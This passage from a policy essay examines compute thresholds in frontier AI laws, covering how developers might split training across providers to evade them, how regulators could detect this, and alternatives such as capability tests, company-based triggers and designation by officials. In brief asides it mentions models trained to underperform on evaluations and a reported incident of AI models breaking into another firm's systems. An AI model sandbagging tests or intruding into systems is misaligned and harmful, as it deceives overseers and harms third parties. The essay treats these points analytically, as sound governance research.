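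The definition gives no percentage for control, so owners cannot avoid it just by holding 49%, as they can under the sanctions rule. Lawyers may still disagree about who controls a company that depends on one investor for its money and chips.

The revenue test affects how much a developer must disclose. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report before releasing a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents. Only large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summaries of their risk assessments. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue limit at $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the increase among several changes that answered opponents' concerns.

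### New York, South Korea and Congress

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now closely follows California's SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 to align the two laws, which take effect in New York on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines an affiliate in the same words as SB 53. The compute threshold and revenue test are also the same, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Unlike California, New York exempts universities that do academic research and requires some connection between the model and the state.

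Before the amendments, the bill applied to developers that had spent at least $100 million on compute, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That test would have raised two accounting questions. The first is whether a five-year lease counts as spending when the developer signs it or as it pays, and the second is whether a parent company's payments count as the developer's. The amended act avoids both by measuring computing operations and revenue.

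New York also has an easier way to fill gaps in the wording. The Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers, has broad power to make rules under the act. California's legislature removed a similar power from SB 53 that would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes for the legislature to make.

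South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since January 2026. Its safety provision covers AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches a threshold, set by decree at 10^26 FLOP. To be covered, a system must also meet the decree's conditions on how advanced its technology is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety or rights. AI businesses responsible for such systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life.

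| Law | Threshold | What the total includes | Who has duties | Role of affiliates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, read with the guidelines | 10^25 FLOP | All computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, with listed exclusions | The provider that puts the model on the EU market | None in the counting rule |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | The original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | Whoever trains the model or starts its training, with more duties for large developers | Their revenue counts towards the $500 million test |
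| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | 10^26 operations | The original run and later modifications | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Their revenue counts towards the $500 million test |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP, plus other conditions | Cumulative computation used for training | AI businesses | None in the safety provision |

None of these laws adds up the training compute of affiliates as such. On this view they do not need to, because each starts with the model's total, and the responsible company is identified only afterwards. This is convincing for the European rule, which presumes systemic risk from the model's total alone, but less so for California, where the definition of a developer also depends on the company's own use of computing power.

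What each set of rules counts can matter as much as the tenfold difference between their thresholds. A developer might spend 9.5×10^25 operations on training and another 10^25 on generating private synthetic data. Its European total would be 1.05×10^26. Its Californian total would be the same if data generation counts, but 9.5×10^25, just under the state's threshold, if it does not.

Congress may add federal rules, which could influence California's definition. Soon after California's governor signed SB 53, the Future of Privacy Forum noted that Congress was introducing frontier-model legislation. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to align its recommendations with any federal definition, to the extent consistent with the statute's purposes.

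### From definition to reported figure

A clear definition of what counts towards a developer's compute total cannot make the developer report all of it, but it does change the kind of misconduct needed to hide some. Lehman could say that it had followed the accounting standard, and no trial ever decided otherwise. A provider that left leased compute out of its European total would have no comparable defence. It would have to give the Commission a false figure or fail to notify at all, which is closer to what Olympus did.

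Olympus is also a reason for caution, because it hid side agreements from its auditor that no definition of control would have revealed. In Europe, too, the first figure comes from the provider. The AI Office can ask for the supporting documents, but it needs some reason to doubt a reported total or to suspect that a provider has left one unreported. The office also has limited capacity. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts its evaluation unit at 36 people. The office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could be valuable, given that an employee told Lehman's auditor about Repo 105. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained this summer that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into another firm's systems. That incident concerned security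 rather than training compute, but it shows how much the office still depends on what companies choose to reveal.

California's regulators receive even less information. SB 53 requires transparency reports to include details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not the amount of training compute. A developer that believes it is below 10^26 operations need not tell anyone how it reached that conclusion. Earlier versions of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature dropped that requirement.

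By 1 January 2027 the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the statute's definitions. Among other things, it must consider whether they are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

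## The view that no outsider can see the whole total

Critics of the model-based thresholds start with California's question of whether anyone but the developer can verify a definition. Even if a rule counts all of a model's training compute, whoever owned the chips, the developer may be the only party able to add it up. Each compute provider knows what it rented out but not what its competitors did, and nobody outside the company knows what ran on the developer's own machines. On this view, leased compute still counts toward the legal total, but leasing spreads the evidence of it across companies.

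Critics worry most about compute structuring, which means dividing or altering AI workloads (computing jobs such as training runs) to avoid a compute rule. The name comes from the banking offence of structuring. But the evidence can also be scattered unintentionally, because large developers rent from several providers for ordinary commercial reasons.

### What one provider can add up

The idea of using providers as a check also comes from banking. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government give compute providers duties like those of banks. A provider would find out who a large customer is and who ultimately owns it, ask what the computing is for, keep records and report high-risk cases. Microsoft had already called for something similar.

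Providers can count a customer's computing because they bill by the hour. At 40% utilisation, one H100 chip performs about 1.4×10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. A provider can calculate this from its invoices without seeing the customer's code or data. Egan and Heim suggested keeping a running total for each customer, with warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the identity checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, since most customers use either very little computing or far more than the threshold, and orders this large usually go through a sales team.

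*Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* (2023), by the same two researchers, argues that governments can control rented computing more flexibly and precisely than exported chips. One advantage is that a customer's access can be cut off.

A customer's total compute can be larger than the amount used to train any one model, however. Egan and Heim note that developers also use compute for experiments and refinement, so their total could be two to four times the compute of the actual training. A customer that rented 1.2×10^26 operations might have trained a model with only 3×10^25 of them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats the customer's total as an upper limit. If the total is below the threshold, the customer cannot have trained a model above the threshold on that provider's chips, but a higher total does not show whether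 the customer did.

Providers hold other data that could narrow it down. Heim and colleagues drew on interviews with providers and on published privacy policies to list what these companies collect:

| Data | Examples | Do providers already collect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, payment details | Yes |
| Billing records | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes |
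| Measurements of the cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes |
| Measurements inside each machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do |
| Contents of the workload | Code, training data, settings | No, by design |

They consider billing records very difficult for a customer to falsify, but identity details much easier. This complicates any scheme that has to recognise the same customer at two companies.

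### Why several providers cannot

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 6×10^25 operations at one provider and runs the later stages, another 5×10^25, at a second. The model is over California's threshold of 10^26. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, each provider would get the 50% warning but not the 80% one.

If the two stages had run in different data centres of one company, that company could have added them up from its own records, which Heim and colleagues call relatively straightforward. Two companies have to compare records, and US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other about their customers. Egan and Heim thought the government could solve this with guidance or a new statute, and pointed out that the antitrust authorities had already accepted well-designed sharing of information about cyberattacks. Cryptographic methods also let two companies find the customers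 they have in common without revealing the others.

Sharing helps only if both companies know they are dealing with the same customer. Egan and Heim proposed that providers identify everyone who owns at least 25% of a customer or exercises substantial control over it. They still expected some customers to hide behind shell companies. They suggested that a government team could investigate suspicious customers individually, because so few companies buy computing on this scale. Having so few customers to check should also keep the cost down. Banks have to check millions of customers, and by one estimate that Egan and Heim cite, US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in 2022 on complying with rules against financial crime.

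Developers that own their data centres are harder to check, because the company that should verify the total is also the one reporting it. Heim and colleagues also worry about providers with close financial ties to a developer, such as Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic, since both sides gain from rapid progress and have reason to collude on false reports. They propose applying the same duties to in-house computing and adding outside scrutiny, including inspections by the regulator.

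Heim and colleagues offer one reason for optimism. A new generation of models typically takes about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is just above today's models, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep each one's share of the next model below it, and few companies have the capacity. This is a good argument for models far above a threshold. For example, a model the size of Grok 4 would need about fifty providers to stay under the European threshold at each. But the argument is weak for models just above a threshold, as the example with two providers shows.

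The law has done little to bring the records together. Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to make US providers report large training runs by foreign customers. It also required companies to declare any cluster with fast enough connections that was capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. At peak speed, such a cluster could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) noted in June that US cloud providers had no binding duty to verify their customers or share that information with the government. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described a bill, RASA, that could lead to rules requiring such checks. The export rule on rented chips, in force since November, gives providers a reason to find out where a customer's parent company is based, but it doesn't reveal how much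 computation went into a particular model.

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), Kryś, Sharma and Egan concluded that work on customer checks and monitoring was progressing too slowly given the risk, although they were unsure how likely anyone was to try compute structuring. Both that paper and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) report that training one model across several sites has become more feasible.

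### The reply from Seferis and Fist

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, answer that the data providers can already collect would be enough if they pooled it. Their case rests on five assumptions, some much safer than others:

| Assumption | How well it holds |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten providers can host the training of a leading model | Plausible because of the cost, and the exact number matters little |
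| Providers can record the key measurements without seeing customers' data | Largely true already |
| Providers can check who their customers are | They collect identity details, but CNAS found no binding US duty to verify them |
| Providers may report large workloads to each other or to a central body | Only partly in place, and dependent on politics |
| Developers want to finish training within about 18 months | Fits normal practice, which is nearer 100 days |

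The method starts with the provider sorting workloads by number of operations, operations per second and the speed of the connections between machines. A workload that exceeds the limit on all three measures counts as training, and one that exceeds only one or two counts as possible training. If the customer declares that it is training a model, the provider accepts that. The limit for operations is far below the legal threshold (for example, 10^24 for a threshold of 10^26) so that the sorting also picks up parts of a larger run.

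The method next gathers one customer's flagged workloads from every provider and adds them up over every possible period between the first start and the last finish. It counts workloads that ran one after another. It also counts workloads that ran at the same time if they exchanged a lot of data, because machines that train one model together normally have to exchange updates. It then combines both kinds. The customer faces an inspection if any of these sums exceeds the legal threshold, or if the work went fast enough to produce a leading model within about three years.

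In this example, a customer used three providers in the first half of a year:

| Provider | Period | Operations (10^25) | Customer's total so far (10^25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January to March | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| B | April to June | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| C | April to June, exchanging data with B | 2.5 | 11.0 |

The total passes 10^26, although no provider supplied more than half of that. Legally, the method is an aggregation rule, closer to the 12-month rule for cash payments to businesses than to the one-day rule for banks. But it adds up compute by customer, so if two affiliates rent separately and nobody connects them, it produces two totals.

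Seferis and Fist argue that disguising a workload does not lower the total, because a customer can add activity to a training run but cannot remove the computation that the training needs. The assumption about time addresses developers who would train slowly enough to stay below the speed limit. Such a developer would need three years or more, and by then its model would be well behind the leading ones.

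Seferis and Fist base this argument on assumptions. They did not test the method on any provider's records, and they give no rates for missed runs or false alarms. They say it would fail if the parts of a training run could operate almost independently, because the parallel workloads would then exchange too little data for anyone to connect them. If such training became practical for leading models, they think regulators might need verification built into the chips. Their paper is also not independent support for the earlier proposals, since *Governing Through the Cloud* had Fist, Egan and Heim among its main authors.

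False alarms may be a bigger problem than Seferis and Fist allow. They accept unnecessary inspections because so few companies can afford to train a leading model. But spreading 10^26 operations over three years takes about 10^18 operations per second, which 1,000 H100 chips can reach at peak speed. That is a small cluster in 2026, so a speed limit this low would also catch companies that are not training leading models.

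At the other extreme, the method would flag the largest developers all the time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 1.7 million H100s, which could perform 10^26 operations in less than two days at 40% utilisation. Adding up workloads by customer could therefore reveal a large developer that regulators had not known about, but for a known developer it would only confirm that the company uses a great deal of computing. An inspector would still have to find out which operations went into which model.

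### Telling training from other work

Software that recognises training runs could help with this. Heim and colleagues cite research in which such software correctly identified AI workloads 95% of the time, across ten kinds of model. They warn against relying on the figure, because the researchers mostly ran the workloads themselves on a few types of hardware. Even 95% may be too low when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large workloads, ten of which are training runs that matter, and the software misclassifies 5% of each group. It would find nine or ten of those training runs and wrongly flag about 50 other workloads.

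*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that nobody has systematically tested this software against customers trying to evade it. The article also draws on a study by RAND, a US research organisation, that uses game theory, the mathematics of how each side responds to the other's choices, to analyse monitoring by cloud providers. According to the article, the RAND study identifies one useful sign of AI work, a high share of chip instructions that pair a multiplication with an addition. The study also concludes that customer checks depend less on a compute threshold than on data that reveal who is using the service and what they intend, which even an exact count of chip-hours doesn't show.

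### Power, heat and unused capacity

Physical evidence is useful because it doesn't come from the developer. The largest training runs draw well over 100 megawatts, which Kryś and colleagues compare to the demand of about 80,000 households. A 100-megawatt run uses more than 600 times as much electricity a day as training BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, which took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. Data centres already have electricity meters, infrared images can show heat from undeclared sites, and satellite photographs can show the buildings and their cooling equipment.

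Photographs and power readings are good for finding large data centres but much weaker for identifying what work they do and for whom. Power readings don't show whether a site is training AI, simulating the climate or running a bank's financial models, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study that measures how often they would mislead. A cloud provider's site may also serve many customers at once. Photographs and meters show a site's capacity and activity, but the threshold applies to the cumulative compute used to train one model.

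One way to connect the two is to look for capacity that the operator can't account for. Under a proposal in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an operator adds up the uses that it has declared and an inspector has verified, then compares the sum with everything its chips could have done. If little is left over, there was no room for a large hidden run. Honest figures may still not match. A developer might declare a run of 10^25 FLOP when the chips performed 1.5×10^25, because they repeated some calculations to save memory. (The European guidelines exclude such repeats, so the lower figure could be the correct one to report.)

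The comparison works far better for small operators than for large ones:

| Operator's chips (H100 equivalents) | Possible operations in 90 days at 40% utilisation | Share taken by a run of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 1.2×10^26 | 80% |
| 400,000 | 1.2×10^27 | 8% |
| 1.7 million | 5.3×10^27 | 2% |

An inspector could detect the missing 80% even with rough accounts. But for a company with 1.7 million chips, the accounts would need to be accurate to within 2%, whereas the European Commission accepts an error of 30% in the estimate for a single model. This check is therefore least precise for the companies most likely to train models above the threshold.

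### Invoices, auditors and inspectors

A developer has to pay all of its compute providers, so its own books cover rentals that no single provider can see in full. An auditor with access to the invoices could add up the rented chip-hours without the providers sharing any data. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million, which would be hard for an auditor to overlook. The books would not show rentals that a parent company or partner paid for, and work on the developer's own chips produces no invoice. Like providers' billing records, invoices also don't show which model the computing was for.

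Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, consider auditing cloud companies to check how much computing capacity they supply to each customer. They rate this method as moderately effective and fairly intrusive, and nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls. It would cover a customer with several providers only if the auditor could combine the providers' data. Because the Bureau of Industry and Security has limited staff and outdated technology, they suggest that it accredit private auditors to do much of the checking, though no such accreditation exists yet.

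Avellar and Grunewald rate checks of export documents as having low effectiveness, because a determined company can forge them or hide behind obscure corporate structures. They rate visits to data centres as highly effective, but visits can also fail. In 2026 US prosecutors indicted three men connected with Super Micro, a server manufacturer, over an alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, inspectors saw dummy servers with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers in place of machines that had already left for China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check the credentials of the company's representatives on arrival against those it submitted beforehand, and test whether the equipment works.

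A successful visit would show that the chips are there, but an inspector of training compute would also need the usage records to learn what those chips had computed over the previous six months.

### People inside the company

Employees can know the purpose of a training run, which meters and invoices don't show. Egan and Heim proposed financial rewards for people who report violations, following a 2022 US law that increased the rewards for tips about money laundering. Heim and colleagues consider whistleblowers especially useful where the developer runs its own data centres and has no independent provider to check it.

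Regulators cannot easily rely on whistleblowers, though. A regulator cannot decide when an employee will come forward, and that employee may know about only one stage of a model's training. Someone also has to act on the report, and Lehman's auditor failed to act when it heard about Repo 105.

The same goes for reports from providers. Egan and Heim note that US banks largely failed to report cash transactions as required between 1972 and 1985, when regulators did not enforce the rule. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports. Compute providers would have even more reason not to report, because a customer near the threshold is by definition one of their largest.

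### A count that stays with the model

All of these methods try to work back to a model from a company or a building, whereas *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes to start with the model. A secure processor next to each AI chip would record how much computation went into every intermediate result and attach the figure to that result in a receipt that others could verify. An inspector could trace the receipts from the finished model back to the random numbers its training started from and add up the computation they record, however many providers or customer accounts had taken part.

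The receipts would have to avoid counting the same work twice when results from many chips are combined, so the processors would need to keep quite detailed records. The receipt system would also need to be in place before training began. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop such features, and another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. Even if work had started when the article appeared in April 2026, regulators could not rely on these receipts before late 2031.

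## The view that the law should count something other than training compute

Audits, pooled records and secure chips would all make a model's reported training compute more accurate. Some critics think this is the wrong task, because even a perfect count will pick out the wrong models if training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. They would base the law on a model's abilities, the company behind it, or the judgement of officials. Each of these alternatives has weaknesses that the financial cases help to show.

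### A weakening sign of capability

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argued early on that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly. On one public leaderboard, the best models with 13 billion parameters or fewer went from an average score of about 39% to 77% in two years. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, with 176 billion. Hooker attributed these gains to better data and training methods.

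These comparisons are about size more than compute. By the formula 6 · P · D, a model with a tenth of the parameters takes just as much compute to train on ten times as much text. Hooker's other objections don't have this problem. Two models can use the same total compute although only one has had safety training, and no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. Executive Order 14110 also set a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological data. One model had already used six times that much compute without clearly posing more risk than earlier models, while two others with biological abilities probably fell outside the definition.

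Later researchers have tried to measure how quickly the link is weakening, usually by asking how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same level of ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, relies on a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models directly but has so little data that it calls its method "quite unreliable". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives one researcher's best guess after reviewing the literature. The highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which weights its data partly by subjective judgement. The last column converts each estimate into the time it would take for an ability that now needs 10^26 FLOP to need only 10^25:

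| Source | Yearly reduction in compute needed | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times | 15 to 40 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 10 times (range 2 to 400) | 12 months (5 to 40) |
| Epoch AI | 10 times (80% interval 2 to 50) | 12 months (7 to 40) |
| MIRI | 60 times | 7 months |

Even the slowest of these rates would make a fixed threshold out of date within a few years.

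*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives some support to those who defend training compute as the legal measure. It found that the advantage of the transformer, the design behind current language models, over an older design grew with the size of the training run. In small runs of about 10^16 FLOP, ten years of better algorithms might have reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 20, less than hardware improved over the same period. If this pattern holds, developers who already use the most compute gain the most from better algorithms, and compute remains a fair sign of who is ahead. But as Epoch AI points out, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so applying the results to runs of 10^23 FLOP is a very long extrapolation.

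### Computation after training

A developer or user can also get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer or attempt a problem many times. *Beyond Training* suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts. No existing threshold counts the computation a model uses to answer.

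Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives some idea of the effect. The best score on its index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Training compute was already growing quickly before then, so it is unlikely to fully explain the faster rise. Models are also getting cheaper to use, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen by a factor of five to ten each year.

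The law could also count the compute used to run a model, but *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) objects that the threshold would then depend on how people use the model as well as on the model itself. One customer might run it once per question and another a thousand times, so the developer could not know the total in advance. Accountants have a similar problem with lease payments that depend on use, and the lease standards leave those payments out of the liability.

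However, the same paper notes that a model at the level of GPT-4 might gain little from 100,000 times more computation per answer, because returns level off until researchers find better methods. Training still matters, although it now accounts for less of a model's performance.

### Tests of capability

A capability trigger would apply legal duties to any model that shows a specified ability, such as carrying out a serious cyberattack. The duties would apply regardless of who owned the chips, how many companies shared the training or when the work took place. A developer could not avoid them by reducing its compute unless the model also became less capable.

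The nearest accounting equivalent to a capability test is measuring an investment at fair value instead of original cost. Fair value applies only to investments on a company's books, which is why Olympus moved its losing ones elsewhere. Capability tests have the same gap, because evaluators can test only the models they know about. Public release makes them aware of most commercial models, but not of those a developer uses only internally.

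Tests also come late, and their results can mislead. Erben and colleagues point out that scores vary with how the tester words the questions, and a low score may mean only that the tester failed to bring out an ability the model has. A developer can also train a model to underperform, or submit a version that differs from the one it later sells. Submitting a different version resembles Lehman's quarter-end balance sheet, which was a poor guide to the bank's position two weeks later.

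Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, warn that if finding a dangerous ability brings new legal duties, developers have a reason not to look for one, and the public relies heavily on developers for this information. A compute threshold doesn't discourage developers from looking, because they have to plan their computing anyway. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that evaluations cannot cover kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. For both reasons, evaluations seem better suited to deciding what precautions a known model needs than to deciding which developers the law covers.

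### Triggers based on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies. (Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House's science office.) Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration, and a legislature could use spending on compute instead of spending on research and development.

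Supporters of a company-based law argue that frontier companies change less quickly than their models do. Such a law also avoids some questions about how to total compute, such as whether to count a failed run twice or how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. It can also cover dangers that don't belong to any one model, such as a stolen research secret or an employee who sabotages safety systems. The United States already regulates many banks and insurers by the characteristics of the company, though it regulates medicines product by product.

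A company might escape this trigger by splitting its spending among affiliates, though it cannot do so by redesigning a model. Suppose a laboratory spends $700 million on research, a sister company spends $200 million on training data, and their parent pays $300 million for rented chips. The group has spent $1.2 billion, yet no single company has reached $1 billion. Yamaichi's five companies similarly each stayed below the Japanese audit limit. The sample wording refers to "an individual or entity" and does not mention affiliates, so a real statute would have to add them, as California's revenue test does.

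Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipate this objection, which they call "accounting shenanigans", and reply that US law already has several remedies:

- Courts can "pierce the veil", which means holding owners responsible for what their company did.
- Bankruptcy courts can pool the assets and debts of related companies.
- Labour law can treat nominally separate businesses as one employer.
- Banking law has tests of common control.

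The last two are better models for a trigger, because a company needs to know whether the law covers it before anyone goes to court. But all four require someone to discover the connection. Enron's guarantee of Chewco's loan and Olympus's pledged deposits were in private contracts, and an ownership chart would not have shown them.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies can claim to be at the frontier. This argument is convincing for a developer that spends many times the limit, but less so for one just above it or for a partnership between companies that do not control each other. A revenue test would also miss a well-funded laboratory that trained a leading model before selling anything.

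Spending is also hard to measure. Erben and colleagues note that there is no standard way to calculate the cost of training a model, and that it is unclear whether to include salaries and experiments. Counting a company's whole research budget avoids dividing costs between models, and auditors already check company spending. But someone must still separate research costs from the cost of serving customers when both use the same chips. A fixed dollar limit would also allow more compute over time. According to *Trends in AI*, a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year. At that rate, the same budget would buy 3.3 times as much after three years.

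Ball and Ramakrishnan concede the larger weakness, which is that a high spending limit, like a high compute threshold, will miss small developers if dangerous abilities spread to them.

### Designation by officials

Officials can also designate individual models regardless of their compute. The European Commission can already do this for models below 10^25 FLOP, and Annex XIII of the AI Act lists the criteria it must consider, such as the number of parameters.

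A panel of independent experts can help the Commission find such models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk or poses a concrete risk at EU level. The alert lets the Commission demand information from the provider. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on these alerts from August 2025 until it gained full powers a year later. But ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) reported the appointment of the 60-member panel only in June 2026, so the alerts can have done little during that year.

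Designation removes the incentive to stay just below a number. US accounting standards changed in a similar way when a judgement replaced FIN 46's calculation. Both approaches give companies less certainty. The United States is a more extreme example. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, writes that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Developers cannot game criteria they have not seen, but they also cannot plan for them, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply them consistently. The factors the Commission must consider, by contrast, are published in Annex XIII.

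Designations, like the names on the US Entity List, cover only what officials have found. The Commission can designate a small but dangerous model once it has evidence. A compute threshold instead puts the first duty on the provider, who knows about the model from the start. Designation also depends on officials being willing to act. If Japan's finance ministry knew from 1991 about Yamaichi's hidden losses, as testimony in the company's inquiry suggests, it let the broker trade for another six years.

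### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept much of this criticism. Heim and Koessler call the argument over whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds "misguided", because a regulator can use both. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) suggests using compute to pick out models for closer examination, and capability tests and risk estimates to help decide what a developer may do with those models.

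The main advantage of training compute is that it can be estimated before training starts. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer has a reliable figure once it commits its chips, between a few days and two weeks before pre-training. Tests of the final model must wait until training ends, months later. Of the alternatives, only a trigger based on planned spending works as early, but it does not show which model needs attention.

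Erben and colleagues agree with Hooker that smaller models will become more capable, but argue that the EU can designate those individually and use the threshold only to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. The reviews would matter more than the new figure, because *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 81 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 165 will exceed 10^25.

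Hooker proposed a self-adjusting threshold that would cover roughly the top 5 to 10% of models each year, ranked on an index of several measures. This would keep the number of covered models manageable, but a developer's duties would depend on what its competitors reported. Erben and colleagues warn that leading laboratories could time their disclosures to move such a threshold.

Another fix is to count "effective compute", which multiplies training compute by the gain from better algorithms and data. Heim and Koessler consider it highly promising. But Epoch AI's range implies that 10^25 FLOP used a year from now could be equivalent to between 2×10^25 and 5×10^26 FLOP at today's efficiency. That is a 25-fold range, which is too uncertain for a regulator to enforce.

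How much it matters that compute is a poor proxy depends on what the threshold triggers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute and cost thresholds for duties such as registration, where including a harmless model does little harm, but calls for careful cost-benefit analysis before a law restricts how developers release models. The European duties fall between these two cases because they go well beyond notification, so a poor proxy is harder to justify for them than for a simple register.

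Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a compromise in which a law could cover every developer that has trained at least one model with 10^26 FLOP, and regulate the whole company. A developer with one model far above the threshold would then gain nothing by keeping its next model just below it. The exact count would matter only for companies whose largest model is close to the threshold.

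## Whether leasing hides compute or only debt

A lease can lower a reported compute total only if the total depends on who owns the equipment or who owes money for it. Technology companies have recently signed very large data-centre leases that keep debt off their balance sheets, and critics have compared the deals to Enron's. Whether the deals could also keep computation out of a model's total depends on what they transfer. Meta has published enough detail about one of them, a project called Hyperion, to trace how it works.

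### How Hyperion works

Hyperion is a data-centre campus under construction in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a US investment firm, own 80% of the joint venture that owns the campus, and Meta owns 20%. Meta (2025) put the development cost at about $27 billion when it announced the deal. Meta said this covers the buildings and long-lived equipment for power, cooling and network connections, and did not list servers.

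Meta had started construction before the venture existed. It contributed the land and the unfinished buildings, the Blue Owl funds contributed about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid Meta about $3 billion. Meta still manages construction, but as a service to the venture.

Most of the money came from lenders. A news report reproduced on invest24, an investors' website, put the financing at more than $27 billion of debt and about $2.5 billion of equity. The borrower was a special purpose vehicle, not Meta. PIMCO, a large bond investor, bought some of the debt. The bonds run for about 24 years, according to The Straits Times' *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026).

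Meta will rent the entire campus. In its filing for the first quarter of 2026, Meta reported that the leases will begin in 2029. Each has a first term of four years, with options to stay for up to 20 years. Rent for the first terms comes to about $12.3 billion.

Meta can leave after four years but the bond lasts 24, so its tenancy is poor security for the debt. Meta therefore gave the venture a residual value guarantee, which is a promise to make up a shortfall in the buildings' value if Meta ends a lease or does not renew it. The guarantee covers the first 16 years, with a threshold that starts at about $28 billion and falls over time. If Meta left the whole campus when the threshold was $24 billion and the buildings were worth $15 billion, it would pay the venture $9 billion, provided the other conditions held. If the buildings were worth $24 billion or more, it would pay nothing. According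 to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025), this guarantee was what led lenders to bid against each other.

Meta has thus kept much of an owner's risk, as Enron did when it guaranteed Chewco's loan, but Meta disclosed its guarantee in its quarterly report.

### What appears in Meta's accounts

At the end of March 2026, Meta's balance sheet showed only its own investment in the venture. The notes to the accounts gave the rest:

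| Item | $ billion | On Meta's balance sheet? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's investment in the venture | 2.4 | Yes |
| Money Meta has still to put in | About 3.3 | No |
| Rent for the first four years | 12.3 | No, because the leases begin in 2029 |
| Residual value guarantee | About 28 | No, because Meta does not think it will probably have to pay |
| Maximum exposure to loss | 46.0 | No, only in the notes |

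(Meta does not state the second figure separately. It is what remains of the maximum exposure after subtracting the other three items.)

The maximum exposure is 19 times the recorded investment, but Meta would lose that much only if it paid all the rent, met its share of the building costs and then left a campus that had become worthless. In 2029 the rent will start to appear as a lease liability, which will cover only the first four years unless Meta is reasonably certain to renew.

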